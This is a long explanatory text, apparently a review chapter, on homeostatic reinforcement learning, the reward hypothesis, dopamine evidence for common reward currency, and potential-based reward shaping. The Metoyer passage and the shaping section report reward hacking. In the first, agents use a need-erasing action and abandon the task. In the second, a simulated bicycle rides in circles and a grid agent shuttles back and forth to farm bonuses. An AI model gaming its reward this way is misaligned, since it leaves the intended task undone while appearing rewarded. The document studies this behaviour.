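The theory also predicts that a portion can be too large. With Euclidean distance, an animal that lacks 3 units of glucose and receives 5 ends up with 2 too many. Its distance from the ideal falls only from 3 to 2, so the reward is 1. Earlier models multiplied portion size by hunger level, so more food was always better. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also considers a drive that counts only shortages, which gives an agent no reason to work off a surplus.

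### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives after each step. The total discounted reward is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once as a loss and once, slightly discounted, as a gain. If the path ends at the set point, where the drive is zero, collecting the terms gives

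G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀. It can raise G only by lowering the sum in the last bracket, which is its total discounted deviation.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the last term is zero and G equals D₀ on every path that ends at the set point. More generally, the total depends only on the first and last states. For example, a path that takes the drive from 5 to 2 to 0 has the same total reward, 5, as one that takes it from 5 to 20, close to death, and then to 0.

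| Path of the drive | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 5, 20, 0 | 3.0 | 4.80 | 5 |

An agent that doesn't discount has no reason to prefer the safe path, because the later relief exactly offsets the suffering. Even with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common setting in machine learning, the difference between the paths is small.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable. This follows only if reward is a *change* in drive. If an agent instead received a penalty at every moment equal to its current drive, the dangerous path would carry a larger total penalty even without discounting. The agents in Singh and colleagues' box experiment had a reward a little like this, since hunger lowered their reward at each step. Robson and Robalino offer another explanation for impatience, deriving it from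 the risk of dying before a later age and from population growth, which makes early offspring count for more.

A learner also has to avoid extreme states without first trying them. An animal can't learn from experience that a body temperature above 45°C is fatal. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time, without knowing at first which direction was better. They rarely went far in the wrong direction by chance, and whenever they turned back, they had already learned that the outward steps were punishing. Among 100,000 agents, none strayed more than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 steps. But nothing in the simulation could kill an agent, and at least one would have died if a distance of 50 units had been fatal.

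### Acting before the need arises

Alcohol lowers body temperature. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, which Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

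Hull's theory can't explain this, because the rats had no temperature deficit when the cue came, and warming up moved them away from the set point. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that noticed the cue could start a warming response or do nothing, and the alcohol followed an hour later in both cases. The value of each choice was the discounted sum of the drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Warming up kept the later deviation smaller, so the agents gradually learned to do it. When the alcohol stopped coming, they overheated, as the rats had. The agents had only two options, so the simulation shows why the response is worth learning but not how a rat discovers it.

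Food is another case where reward comes early, because an animal enjoys a meal long before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses the food's taste and smell to estimate how it will change the body's internal state, and calculates reward from that estimate. The internal state changes later, depending on what the food actually contains.

A 1969 experiment separated the sensation of drinking from the water's effect on the body. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouths of one group and straight into the stomachs of another. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they had drunk enough. The second group never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst equally well. When other animals received water by both routes, they stopped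 after the same total amount, whatever the mixture. The animals learned which key to peck from the sensation of drinking, but the amount of water in their bodies determined when they stopped.

This explains why food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, and why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Errors in the estimate can also lead to overeating. But the mouth isn't the only source of information. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a later study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

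### Drives in deep networks

Researchers have since given such rewards to agents controlled by neural networks. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues built a simulated four-legged animal that had to balance two nutrients, which it got from red and blue food. Its network received its posture, the nearby food and its nutrient levels as inputs, and controlled eight joints. The reward was the fall in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and the set point, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort.

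The researchers compared the simulated animal's diet with those of real species. An animal that can get only unbalanced food must eat too much of one nutrient or too little of another, and species differ in how they compromise. The simulation reproduced three known patterns by changing only the metabolism, not the reward or the learning method. For example, when a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, the animal exceeded its target for one by as much as it fell short of its target for the other. The researchers designed each metabolism with these patterns in mind, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, but it shows that two animals with the same feelings can eat quite differently because their bodies differ.

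An agent may also find a way to relieve a drive without meeting the need. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three artificial needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The total relief could never exceed the starting drive of 0.75, because later gains and losses cancel, as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof. In all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more than 0.75 by reaching the goal.

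Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero. The best strategy was to use it once or twice and still go to the goal. But agents with this action learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and their behaviour stayed close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 per use, they learned the task in every run. A limit on total satisfaction therefore made abandoning the task a worse strategy than completing it, but didn't ensure that a standard learning method would find the better strategy.

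### Why satisfaction fades

The pleasure of a meal fades as the drive to eat falls. But people also get used to a higher salary or a better house, which no bodily deficit explains. Rayo and Becker (2005) argue in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* that a feeling with limited range and precision is most useful if it measures outcomes against a moving reference point.

In their model, happiness ranges from 0 to 1, and an individual can't rank two options whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. Suppose this amount is 0.05, and a forager is choosing between a tree that yields 10 figs on average and one that yields 11. Each tree's harvest varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 figs. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no figs to 1 at 100 figs, the trees differ in expected happiness by only 0.01, so the forager can't tell which is better.

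Now suppose that happiness is 0 below 10.5 figs and 1 above. The better tree passes this mark about 60% of the time and the worse one about 40%, so their average happiness differs by 0.2, and the forager can choose correctly. Rayo and Becker prove that a single step like this is the best possible happiness function in their model. As the individual's perception gets sharper, the best step position approaches the expected harvest from the best choice.

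In a good season, when the trees yield 50 and 51 figs, a step at 10.5 is useless, because both trees almost always make the forager happy. The step has to move to about 50.5. If good conditions tend to last, the forager's own last harvest is a good guide to where it should be. If everyone faces the same weather, the harvests of others are informative too. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples, the best reference point combines them:

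reference point = own last harvest + others' harvest now − others' last harvest

Suppose a forager collected 10 figs last week while others averaged 12, and this week the others average 15. The forager's reference point is now 13, so a harvest of 12 disappoints, even though it is more than last week's. If everyone collects the same amounts next week, the reference point drops to 12, and the forager is content despite still having less than the others.

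An individual that always chooses well has the same expected happiness in every period, however rich it becomes, and only luck makes it happier or less happy than usual. If the reference point follows past harvests, a forward-looking individual might do badly on purpose now to be more easily pleased later. Rayo and Becker answer that people may not foresee how they will adapt, or that the reference point may follow what they *could* have achieved, which doing badly on purpose doesn't change.

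Robson and Robalino reach a similar result from noise in the brain. They compare utility to a voltmeter, which is useful only when set to roughly the right range. In their model, an individual perceives only which band an outcome falls in, and guesses when two outcomes fall in the same band. A single dividing line works best at the median outcome, and the individual then chooses wrongly 25% of the time. Nine lines that divide the outcomes into ten equally likely bands reduce this to 5%.

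A simple rule can move the lines to these positions. Whenever an outcome falls between two lines, both move slightly towards each other, so they crowd together where outcomes are common. Robson and Robalino simulated nine lines over 100,000 periods and permanently improved the outcomes after the first 20,000. Average utility jumped, then sank back to its old level as the lines moved up. If outcomes keep improving, the lines never quite catch up, and average utility stays higher. Robson and Robalino suggest this is one reason people like rising wages.

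Robson and Robalino's evidence is stronger for brain activity than for happiness. In two monkeys, the firing of dopamine neurons in response to unexpected juice closely matched the utility that researchers had inferred from the monkeys' choices. But dopamine may reflect wanting rather than liking, and they call the step from neural activity to felt pleasure tentative. They also cite a survey in which students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with life, although the Michigan students expected Californians to be happier. This fits adaptation, but it might also mean that sunshine matters less than people think.

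A moving reference point would be dangerous for some needs, because an animal that got used to thirst the way people get used to a salary would die. Keramati and Gutkin keep the set point fixed, though they suggest that one that shifts with experience might help to explain drug addiction. Presumably the reference point should move when the environment changes what an animal can achieve, but stay fixed when the body's requirements haven't changed.

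### Curiosity, play and company

Many rewards don't correct any obvious deficit. The theory can explain why, in Keramati and Gutkin's example, people don't play chess on an empty stomach, since hunger reduces the value of everything else, but it doesn't explain why they play once they have eaten. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system in the body, and they leave out novelty and company. They also note that survival is a means to reproduction, and that a parent may sacrifice its own stability for its young.

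One response is to add a need for novelty, as Metoyer did. This makes the mathematics work, but it explains little without independent evidence of a set point, because a theorist could invent a need for anything an animal enjoys. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues treat curiosity as a separate, complementary reward that helps an agent discover what will meet its needs. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether rewards for curiosity are enough to keep an agent's energy level stable. Food would raise the agent's energy but give no direct reward.

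Company may be easier to include, because one agent's drive can depend on another's condition. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studies pairs of agents that are rewarded for reducing their drives and can sense each other's internal state. According to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), agents that could observe a partner's state failed to care for the partner unless that state also affected their own.

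### Is pleasure what animals pursue?

Even if reward is a fall in drive and pleasure is how that fall feels, animals do not necessarily act in order to feel pleasure. Castelfranchi (2016) argues in *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* that people usually aim at things in the world, and that a true hedonist, who acts for the sake of the feeling, is the exception. Many of the goals people reach, such as turning off a light, bring no particular pleasure. He thinks pleasure is mainly a signal for learning. It marks an outcome, perhaps an accidental one, as worth pursuing in future, and the outcome then becomes the goal.

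In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers gives pleasure a larger part in decisions. People consider an option by imagining it. The brain's evaluation systems respond with pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how they picture the option. On this view, to desire something is to represent it as pleasant. Carruthers also holds that pleasure represents *adaptive value*, roughly how good something is for the organism, though the organism need not think of it in those terms. Pleasure can therefore be mistaken, as when someone enjoys the sweetness of saccharin, which provides no energy.

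Castelfranchi and Carruthers disagree about how often pleasure enters into a decision, but neither makes pleasure the goal. A thirsty person who feels pleasure when imagining a glass of water still wants the water. Addictive behaviour can't settle whether pleasure is the goal, because an animal that presses a lever for a pleasant drug may have learned to repeat an action that was followed by pleasure. A better test would involve someone who knew that a device produced only pleasure but had never tried it. If pleasure were the goal, that knowledge alone would be a reason to switch the device on, whereas if pleasure only affects learning, the device would have no appeal until after the first use.

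## Can a single number cover everything an agent needs?

Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines hunger, thirst and other bodily needs into one number. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that whatever people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. This signal is a *scalar*, or single number. The alternative is a *vector*, a list of numbers that the agent keeps separate, such as one for food and one for water.

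### One reward in a rich world

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and argued that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, serves to maximise reward. They argued that in a rich enough world, even a trivial reward makes many abilities useful, so those abilities don't each need a reward of their own. Their example is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand how tides move stones. It could collect more by persuading people to help, or by founding a company that gathers pebbles.

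The example shows that the abilities would be useful to a pebble collector, but not that a learner would acquire them. In a 2021 AIhub interview, *What is AI?*, Sutton said that reward is enough to specify the problem, but not to solve it. In Singh and colleagues' worm experiment, agents rewarded only for eating did worse than agents that moved at random, even though that reward specified the problem perfectly.

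### Why fixed weights fail

The pebble collector has only one goal, whereas an animal has to eat, drink, avoid injury and find a mate. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that an agent with conflicting objectives needs a vector of rewards. They accept that a single reward could produce learning, imitation and some use of language. But Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar can represent several objectives as a weighted sum, and Vamplew and colleagues object that fixed weights put some good solutions out of reach.

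Suppose an animal has to choose one place to spend the dry season, and will die unless it gets at least 3 units of food and 3 of water.

| Place | Food | Water | Sum with equal weights (0.5 each) | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Lake | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Marsh | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose an animal needs both food and water. The orchard has 10 units of food and no water, the lake has 10 units of water and no food, and the marsh has 4 units of each, so the animal can survive only at the marsh. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the orchard scores 10w, the lake scores 10(1 − w) and the marsh always scores 4. Either the orchard or the lake scores at least 5 whatever w is, so the marsh never gets the highest score.

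The last column, min(food, water), is also a single number, and it is highest for the marsh. So the weighted sum fails because its weights are fixed, not because it is a scalar. An extra unit of the scarcer resource raises the minimum by 1, while an extra unit of the other adds nothing. Keramati and Gutkin's drive also gives the marsh the highest reward. If drive is the straight-line distance from a set point of 5 for each resource, an animal that starts with nothing gets a reward of about 5.7 from the marsh and 0 from the orchard or the lake.

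The example works only because the animal chooses once. If it could alternate between the orchard and the lake, it would average 5 units of each, which is better than the marsh. In standard long-running tasks, an agent can mix its behaviour in this way. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for every best trade-off between average rewards in these tasks, some set of fixed weights ranks that trade-off first or tied for first.

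An animal might toss a coin to choose where to spend the whole season. It can expect 5 units of each resource on average, but it is certain to die because each place lacks a resource it needs. Its reward therefore has to take the smallest resource amount in each possible outcome and then average those amounts, which gives the coin toss a score of 0. Averaging each resource first and then taking the minimum would give it 5.

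The minimum also requires the animal to keep track of what it has already consumed. If it eats 4 units of food and then drinks 4 units of water, the minimum stays at 0 while it eats and rises to 4 as it drinks. Drinking earns a reward only because the animal has already eaten, so its state has to include its food level.

Silver and colleagues regard tasks with several objectives as special cases of the general problem of maximising one reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector of length one. Their best argument for vectors is that they help an agent adapt when its priorities change. An agent that has learned separately how much food and how much water each place provides can re-rank the places as soon as it becomes thirsty, whereas an agent that has stored only a total can't recover the separate amounts.

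The same problem arises when people train AI systems by comparing their outputs. According to *LEMUR* (2026), the usual method combines these comparisons into one reward, which can mix up distinct criteria. *LEMUR* instead learns a separate reward for each objective. Vamplew and colleagues also warn that an agent may sacrifice whatever a single reward leaves out, although a vector of separate rewards can leave things out too.

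### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. They show that the hypothesis holds for a goal exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
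| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before A and before B multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience. |

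The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank all gambles by the expected value of some number u, called the utility. These four axioms are enough for a scalar reward, because a designer could reward the agent with the change in u at each step. But that reward might depend on everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the agent's latest experience.

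The fifth axiom makes a Markov reward possible. If t is one experience and h is the history that follows it, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This has the same form as the learned values in the stream example, except that the discount γ can vary between experiences. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a preference if and only if all five axioms hold.

Sensible people violate the fifth axiom. Someone might prefer pizza to curry for dinner, but prefer curry if they had pizza for lunch. Putting the same lunch before both dinners then reverses the preference. The axiom doesn't allow this, because multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it but not reverse it. A reward can express this preference if it depends on both lunch and dinner, but not if it depends on dinner alone.

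Continuity rules out absolute priorities, such as a rule that safety always comes first and money only breaks ties. Someone who followed this rule would refuse any risk of death, however small, for any amount of money. Few people live this way, since most accept a small risk of death when they drive across town to save money. Vamplew and colleagues are right that a single number can't in general represent such a rule, but probably few agents should follow one.

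In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, a robot on a grid may move in any of four directions as long as it always keeps to the same one. If the robot's state includes only its position, no Markov reward can make these four behaviours better than all others.

Some goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the agent's current state and action. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms but doesn't mind which goes with which. For red in the kitchen and blue in the hall to beat red in both rooms, blue must earn more than red in the hall. But for blue in the kitchen and red in the hall to beat blue in both rooms, red must earn more than blue in the hall, so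 no reward based only on the room and the button can meet both requirements. If the robot's state included the last button it pressed, the designer could reward it for switching.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments and found that, in nearly every setting they tried, rewards could not express some of the tasks. They also provide an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them, so a designer has to know where the agent will operate. An inherited reward presumably faces the same difficulty, because a species can't give its young a different reward function for each place they might be born.

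### One currency or many in the brain?

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has to compare food with water. Neuroscientists call a shared scale of value on which a brain could make such comparisons a *common currency*. Much of the evidence comes from neurons that release dopamine. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reviews recordings from monkeys in which these neurons responded to a reward's value, its probability and the product of the two. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which their responses closely matched the difference between the sum of future rewards and the predicted sum. This difference is the prediction error δ from reinforcement learning, and on the standard view, dopamine carries it as a single teaching signal.

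Vamplew and colleagues point out that a prediction error isn't a reward, since a fully expected reward releases no dopamine. They accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may represent the value of different rewards on something like a common scale, but note that food has a higher value there when the animal is hungry, and water when it is thirsty. They take this as evidence against a single objective, but a single number can produce the same shift. If the number is the smaller of the animal's food and water levels, for example, extra food raises it only when food is the scarcer of the two. The brain recordings are therefore evidence against adding up rewards with fixed weights, but they are consistent with a single number that depends on the animal's condition.

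They also argue that no single signal could combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. This is unconvincing because a scalar reward can include a large penalty for an injury that is getting worse by the second and a small one for a missed meal.

Neurons that distinguish between kinds of reward are better evidence that the brain tracks each kind separately. *Reward Bases* reports that some dopamine neurons respond more to prediction errors about one type of reward than another. It also cites a study that delivered food or water straight into animals' stomachs. Separate groups of dopamine neurons became more active after each, and how strongly a neuron responded to food was unrelated to how strongly it responded to water. A brain with separate predictions for each reward could change how much weight it gave them as its needs changed, without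 relearning where each reward is.

Two studies published together in *Nature* in 2025 found a different kind of variety. In one, *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) examined how steeply individual neurons discount the future. With a single discount rate, a small immediate reward can have the same value as a larger delayed one. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an immediate reward of 0.81 and a reward of 1 two steps away both have a value of 0.81. A second estimate with γ at 0.5 distinguishes them, giving the immediate reward a value of 0.81 and the delayed one a value of 0.25. The ratio between the two estimates depends only on the delay, so the delay can be calculated without knowing the reward's size.

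In the experiment, mice smelled one of four odours, each signalling that water would arrive after a particular delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others responded almost as much to odours for longer ones. In their preprint, Masset and colleagues analysed 50 neurons and estimated that each second of delay reduced a reward's value to 56% on average, with wide variation between neurons. For the three longer delays, the researchers could work out the water's arrival time more accurately from this mixture of rates than from a model with a single rate. Among 43 neurons also recorded in a second task, those that discounted delayed rewards less steeply in one task tended to do so in the other. A study of rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found that time horizons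 also differ between regions of the striatum, a brain area that receives much of this dopamine.

In the other *Nature* study, Margarida Sousa and colleagues varied both the size and the timing of rewards. According to *Many Possible Futures* (2025), an account from their institute, the Champalimaud Foundation, some neurons were "optimistic" and responded more to unexpectedly large rewards, while "pessimistic" ones responded more to disappointments. Together, the neurons carried a map of how large future rewards might be and when they might come. In simulations, agents with access to such a map made better decisions when rewards changed over time or depended on needs such as hunger.

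Neither study shows that the brain has several final goals, or even several primary rewards. The mice in Masset and colleagues' odour task were all waiting for water. Only their predictions about reward varied, and an agent can make many predictions about a single reward. The reward hypothesis is about what an agent maximises and doesn't limit how much information it stores to do so.

But a mixture of discount rates does raise a problem for the fifth axiom. Suppose an animal values rewards by averaging the estimates from γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. It prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 1.8 two steps later, which is worth 0.95. If both rewards are delayed by one more step, their values become 0.70 and 0.77, and its preference reverses. People and other animals often show this pattern, and Masset and colleagues suggest that it may arise because different neurons discount at different constant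 rates. Bowling and colleagues would answer that people's behavior while pursuing a goal is a poor guide to the goal itself.

### The evolutionary critique

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field. Hamidi and Deacon, in a critique first posted in 2025, challenge the hypothesis on evolutionary grounds. They accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argue that living things violate two of its axioms. They also concede that having many drives doesn't rule out a scalar reward, even when the weights on those drives change with the agent's condition.

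The Completeness axiom is about the prospects that one agent compares. Hamidi and Deacon's case against it rests on the lack of a common scale for grass and grasshoppers. But a monkey never has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper, so the lack of a ranking between species is little evidence against the axiom. The fact that organisms only have to be viable doesn't help their case either. Viability gives a complete ranking, because it puts every viable outcome above every fatal one and treats outcomes within each group as equal. A scalar that is 1 for survival and 0 for death represents this ranking.

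Their argument against Independence is stronger. They point out that many bodily needs work as limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise, and give the example of gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk. Suppose a forager wants as many figs as possible while keeping its average daily risk of death at or below 1%. The far trees yield 10 figs a day at a 2% risk, and the near trees yield 3 at no risk. The far trees exceed the limit, so the forager prefers the near ones. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether it goes out or stays at home, with no figs and no risk. Going to the far trees on half the days yields an average of 5 figs at a 1% risk, which is within the limit, while the near trees yield 1.5. The forager now prefers the far trees, which violates Independence.

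The forager's best plan is to visit the far trees on half its days and the near trees on the other half, for an average of 6.5 figs. A scalar reward can make this mixture tie for best. If each fig adds 1 to the reward and each percentage point of risk subtracts 3.5, the far trees and the near trees are both worth 3, and so is any mixture of them. But this reward gives the forager no reason to choose the mixture over visiting the far trees every day, which would break the limit.

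The example shows that scalar rewards can't express every sensible instruction. A designer may well want to limit a machine's average risk. Whether animals have goals of this form is less clear, because an animal's death depends on what actually happens to it rather than on its average risk. If selection favours the forager with the most expected descendants, the forager should weigh each day's risk against that day's figs, and a forager that does this satisfies Independence. Hamidi and Deacon show that limits on averages violate Independence, but not that organisms' limits are of this kind.

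Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal is a preference over histories, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) leaves a full study of other assumptions to future work. The rest is about which design learns better. Hamidi and Deacon cite experiments in which agents built from several competing "selves" outperformed agents with one combined reward in complex, changing environments. These findings are compatible with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which establishes which goals a reward can express but not how quickly an agent learns to achieve them.

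## When do rewards for intermediate steps leave the goal unchanged?

Designers often add shaping rewards for intermediate steps so that a slow learner gets feedback sooner, but these rewards can change what the agent learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

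Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre it cycles while getting closer to a distant goal, and 0 while getting farther away. A circle with a radius of 30 metres is about 188 metres around, and the agent gets closer for half of it, so each lap earns about 94. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 and ends the task. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, circling earns more by the eleventh lap and can continue forever. Any loop that changes the distance to the goal earns reward, because riding away doesn't cancel what the agent earned by getting closer.

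Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at one end. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal, the agent gains 1 each time it steps back and then forward, so it can keep collecting reward without ever reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move back removes this gain.

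| Bonus | One move forward | One move back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 forward, −3 back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the one-sided bonus, an agent can earn more than the 100 at the goal by shuttling back and forth long enough. The two-sided bonus prevents this, because shuttling loses the agent exactly as much reward as it did before the bonus was added.

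### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this repair. The designer gives each state a *potential*, Φ (phi), a number that estimates how promising the state is. The bonus for each step is

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its total discounted bonus is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

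The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, which removes the first term. If the task never ends, the term shrinks toward zero with γᵀ, as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so the bonus changes the total reward for every behaviour by the same amount. The best and nearly best behaviours therefore stay the same.

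For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the agent gains 1 for each metre it moves closer and loses 1 for each metre it moves away, so its total for a full lap is zero.

Such a bonus can speed up learning for the monkey at the stream, which chooses between a sour berry that ends the outing and a log that leads to the fig tree. A good potential would equal the values the monkey eventually learned with γ at 0.9: 0.81 at the stream, 0.9 at the log and 1 at the tree. A bad potential might be −1 at the log, because the log looks slippery, and 0 elsewhere.

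| Move | Reward | Bonus with good potential | Bonus with bad potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | 0.3 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Stream to log | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Log to tree | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Eat the fig | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With the good potential, every move on the way to the fig brings a total of zero, while the berry brings −0.51. The monkey learns that the berry was a mistake as soon as it eats it, even if it has never seen the tree. With the bad potential, the fig is still better than the berry by the same 0.51 overall, because the +1 for leaving the log makes up for the −0.9 for stepping onto it. But a monkey that has just lost 0.9 may not try the log again for a long time.

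Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, no other kind of bonus for single steps is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that other bonuses can still preserve it under extra assumptions.

Potentials can also reward sub-goals. In one task Klassen describes, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Suppose the task should take about 50 steps. The potential starts at −45, rises by 10 with each flag, and rises by the last 5 when the agent reaches the goal. The agent gets a reward for each flag, but every route that finishes the task earns the same total bonus of 45, so the bonuses don't make a slow route more attractive.

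### Liking as an early estimate

Dayan (2022) proposes in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* that the pleasure of a taste is a bonus of this kind. The proposal builds on a distinction that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues drew between "liking", the pleasure a food gives, and "wanting", the motivation to get it. Researchers measure liking in animals by watching movements of the face and mouth. Opioids alter these reactions. Changes in dopamine mostly don't, although dopamine is central to wanting. Wanting can persist without liking, as when people with an addiction crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

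Like Keramati and Gutkin, Dayan treats taste and smell as an early estimate of what a food will do for the body. In Dayan's account, this estimate is the potential, and nutrition is the reward. The gut assesses nutrition much later, which confirms or corrects the estimate. Experiments can separate taste from nutrition by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers another into its stomach. Dayan interprets the results as showing that taste and smell quickly determine liking, while the gut's slower assessment determines wanting and how much the animal eats in the long run.

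Dayan's first simulation had a single food. The animal found a morsel 30% of the time, and digestion produced a reward of 1 at the tenth step. The animal slowly learned that its starting situation was worth 0.3. The animal learned this value much faster when the taste raised the potential to 1 until digestion was complete. In another version, the potential faded before digestion had finished, and the learned value rose quickly, dipped for a while and then recovered.

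The main simulation compared three versions. Dayan used a learning rate of 0.4 and no discounting, so the bonus was Φ(next) − Φ(now).

| Flavour | Sweetness (potential) | Nutrition (reward) | Learned value after one taste | Final learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet but not nutritious | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nutritious but not sweet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Matched | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Tasting the sweet food raises the potential from 0 to 2, giving a prediction error of 2, and the learning rule adds 0.4 times this error to the animal's estimate. When digestion later yields nothing, the potential drops back to 0, which produces an error of −2. With each exposure, this negative error moves one step earlier, until it cancels the gain from the sweet taste. The animal may still like the taste, but it no longer has a reason to seek the food.

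The nutritious food without sweetness produces a signal only from the gut. If that signal arrives at the tenth step, the food's value doesn't begin to rise until the eleventh exposure, but it ends up the highest of the three. The matched food gains value quickly and keeps it, because the signal from digestion is consistent with the prediction based on taste.

Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared all three flavours in this way, so the results are predictions. Some existing evidence fits them. Sucralose, a sweetener without nutritional value, activates dopamine neurons, as expected if these neurons respond to an early estimate, and one study found that it released as much dopamine as sugar in one part of the striatum. Fructose fits less well because it apparently fails to produce the later gut signal that should sustain wanting, even though it is useful to the body and can taste sweeter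 than glucose.

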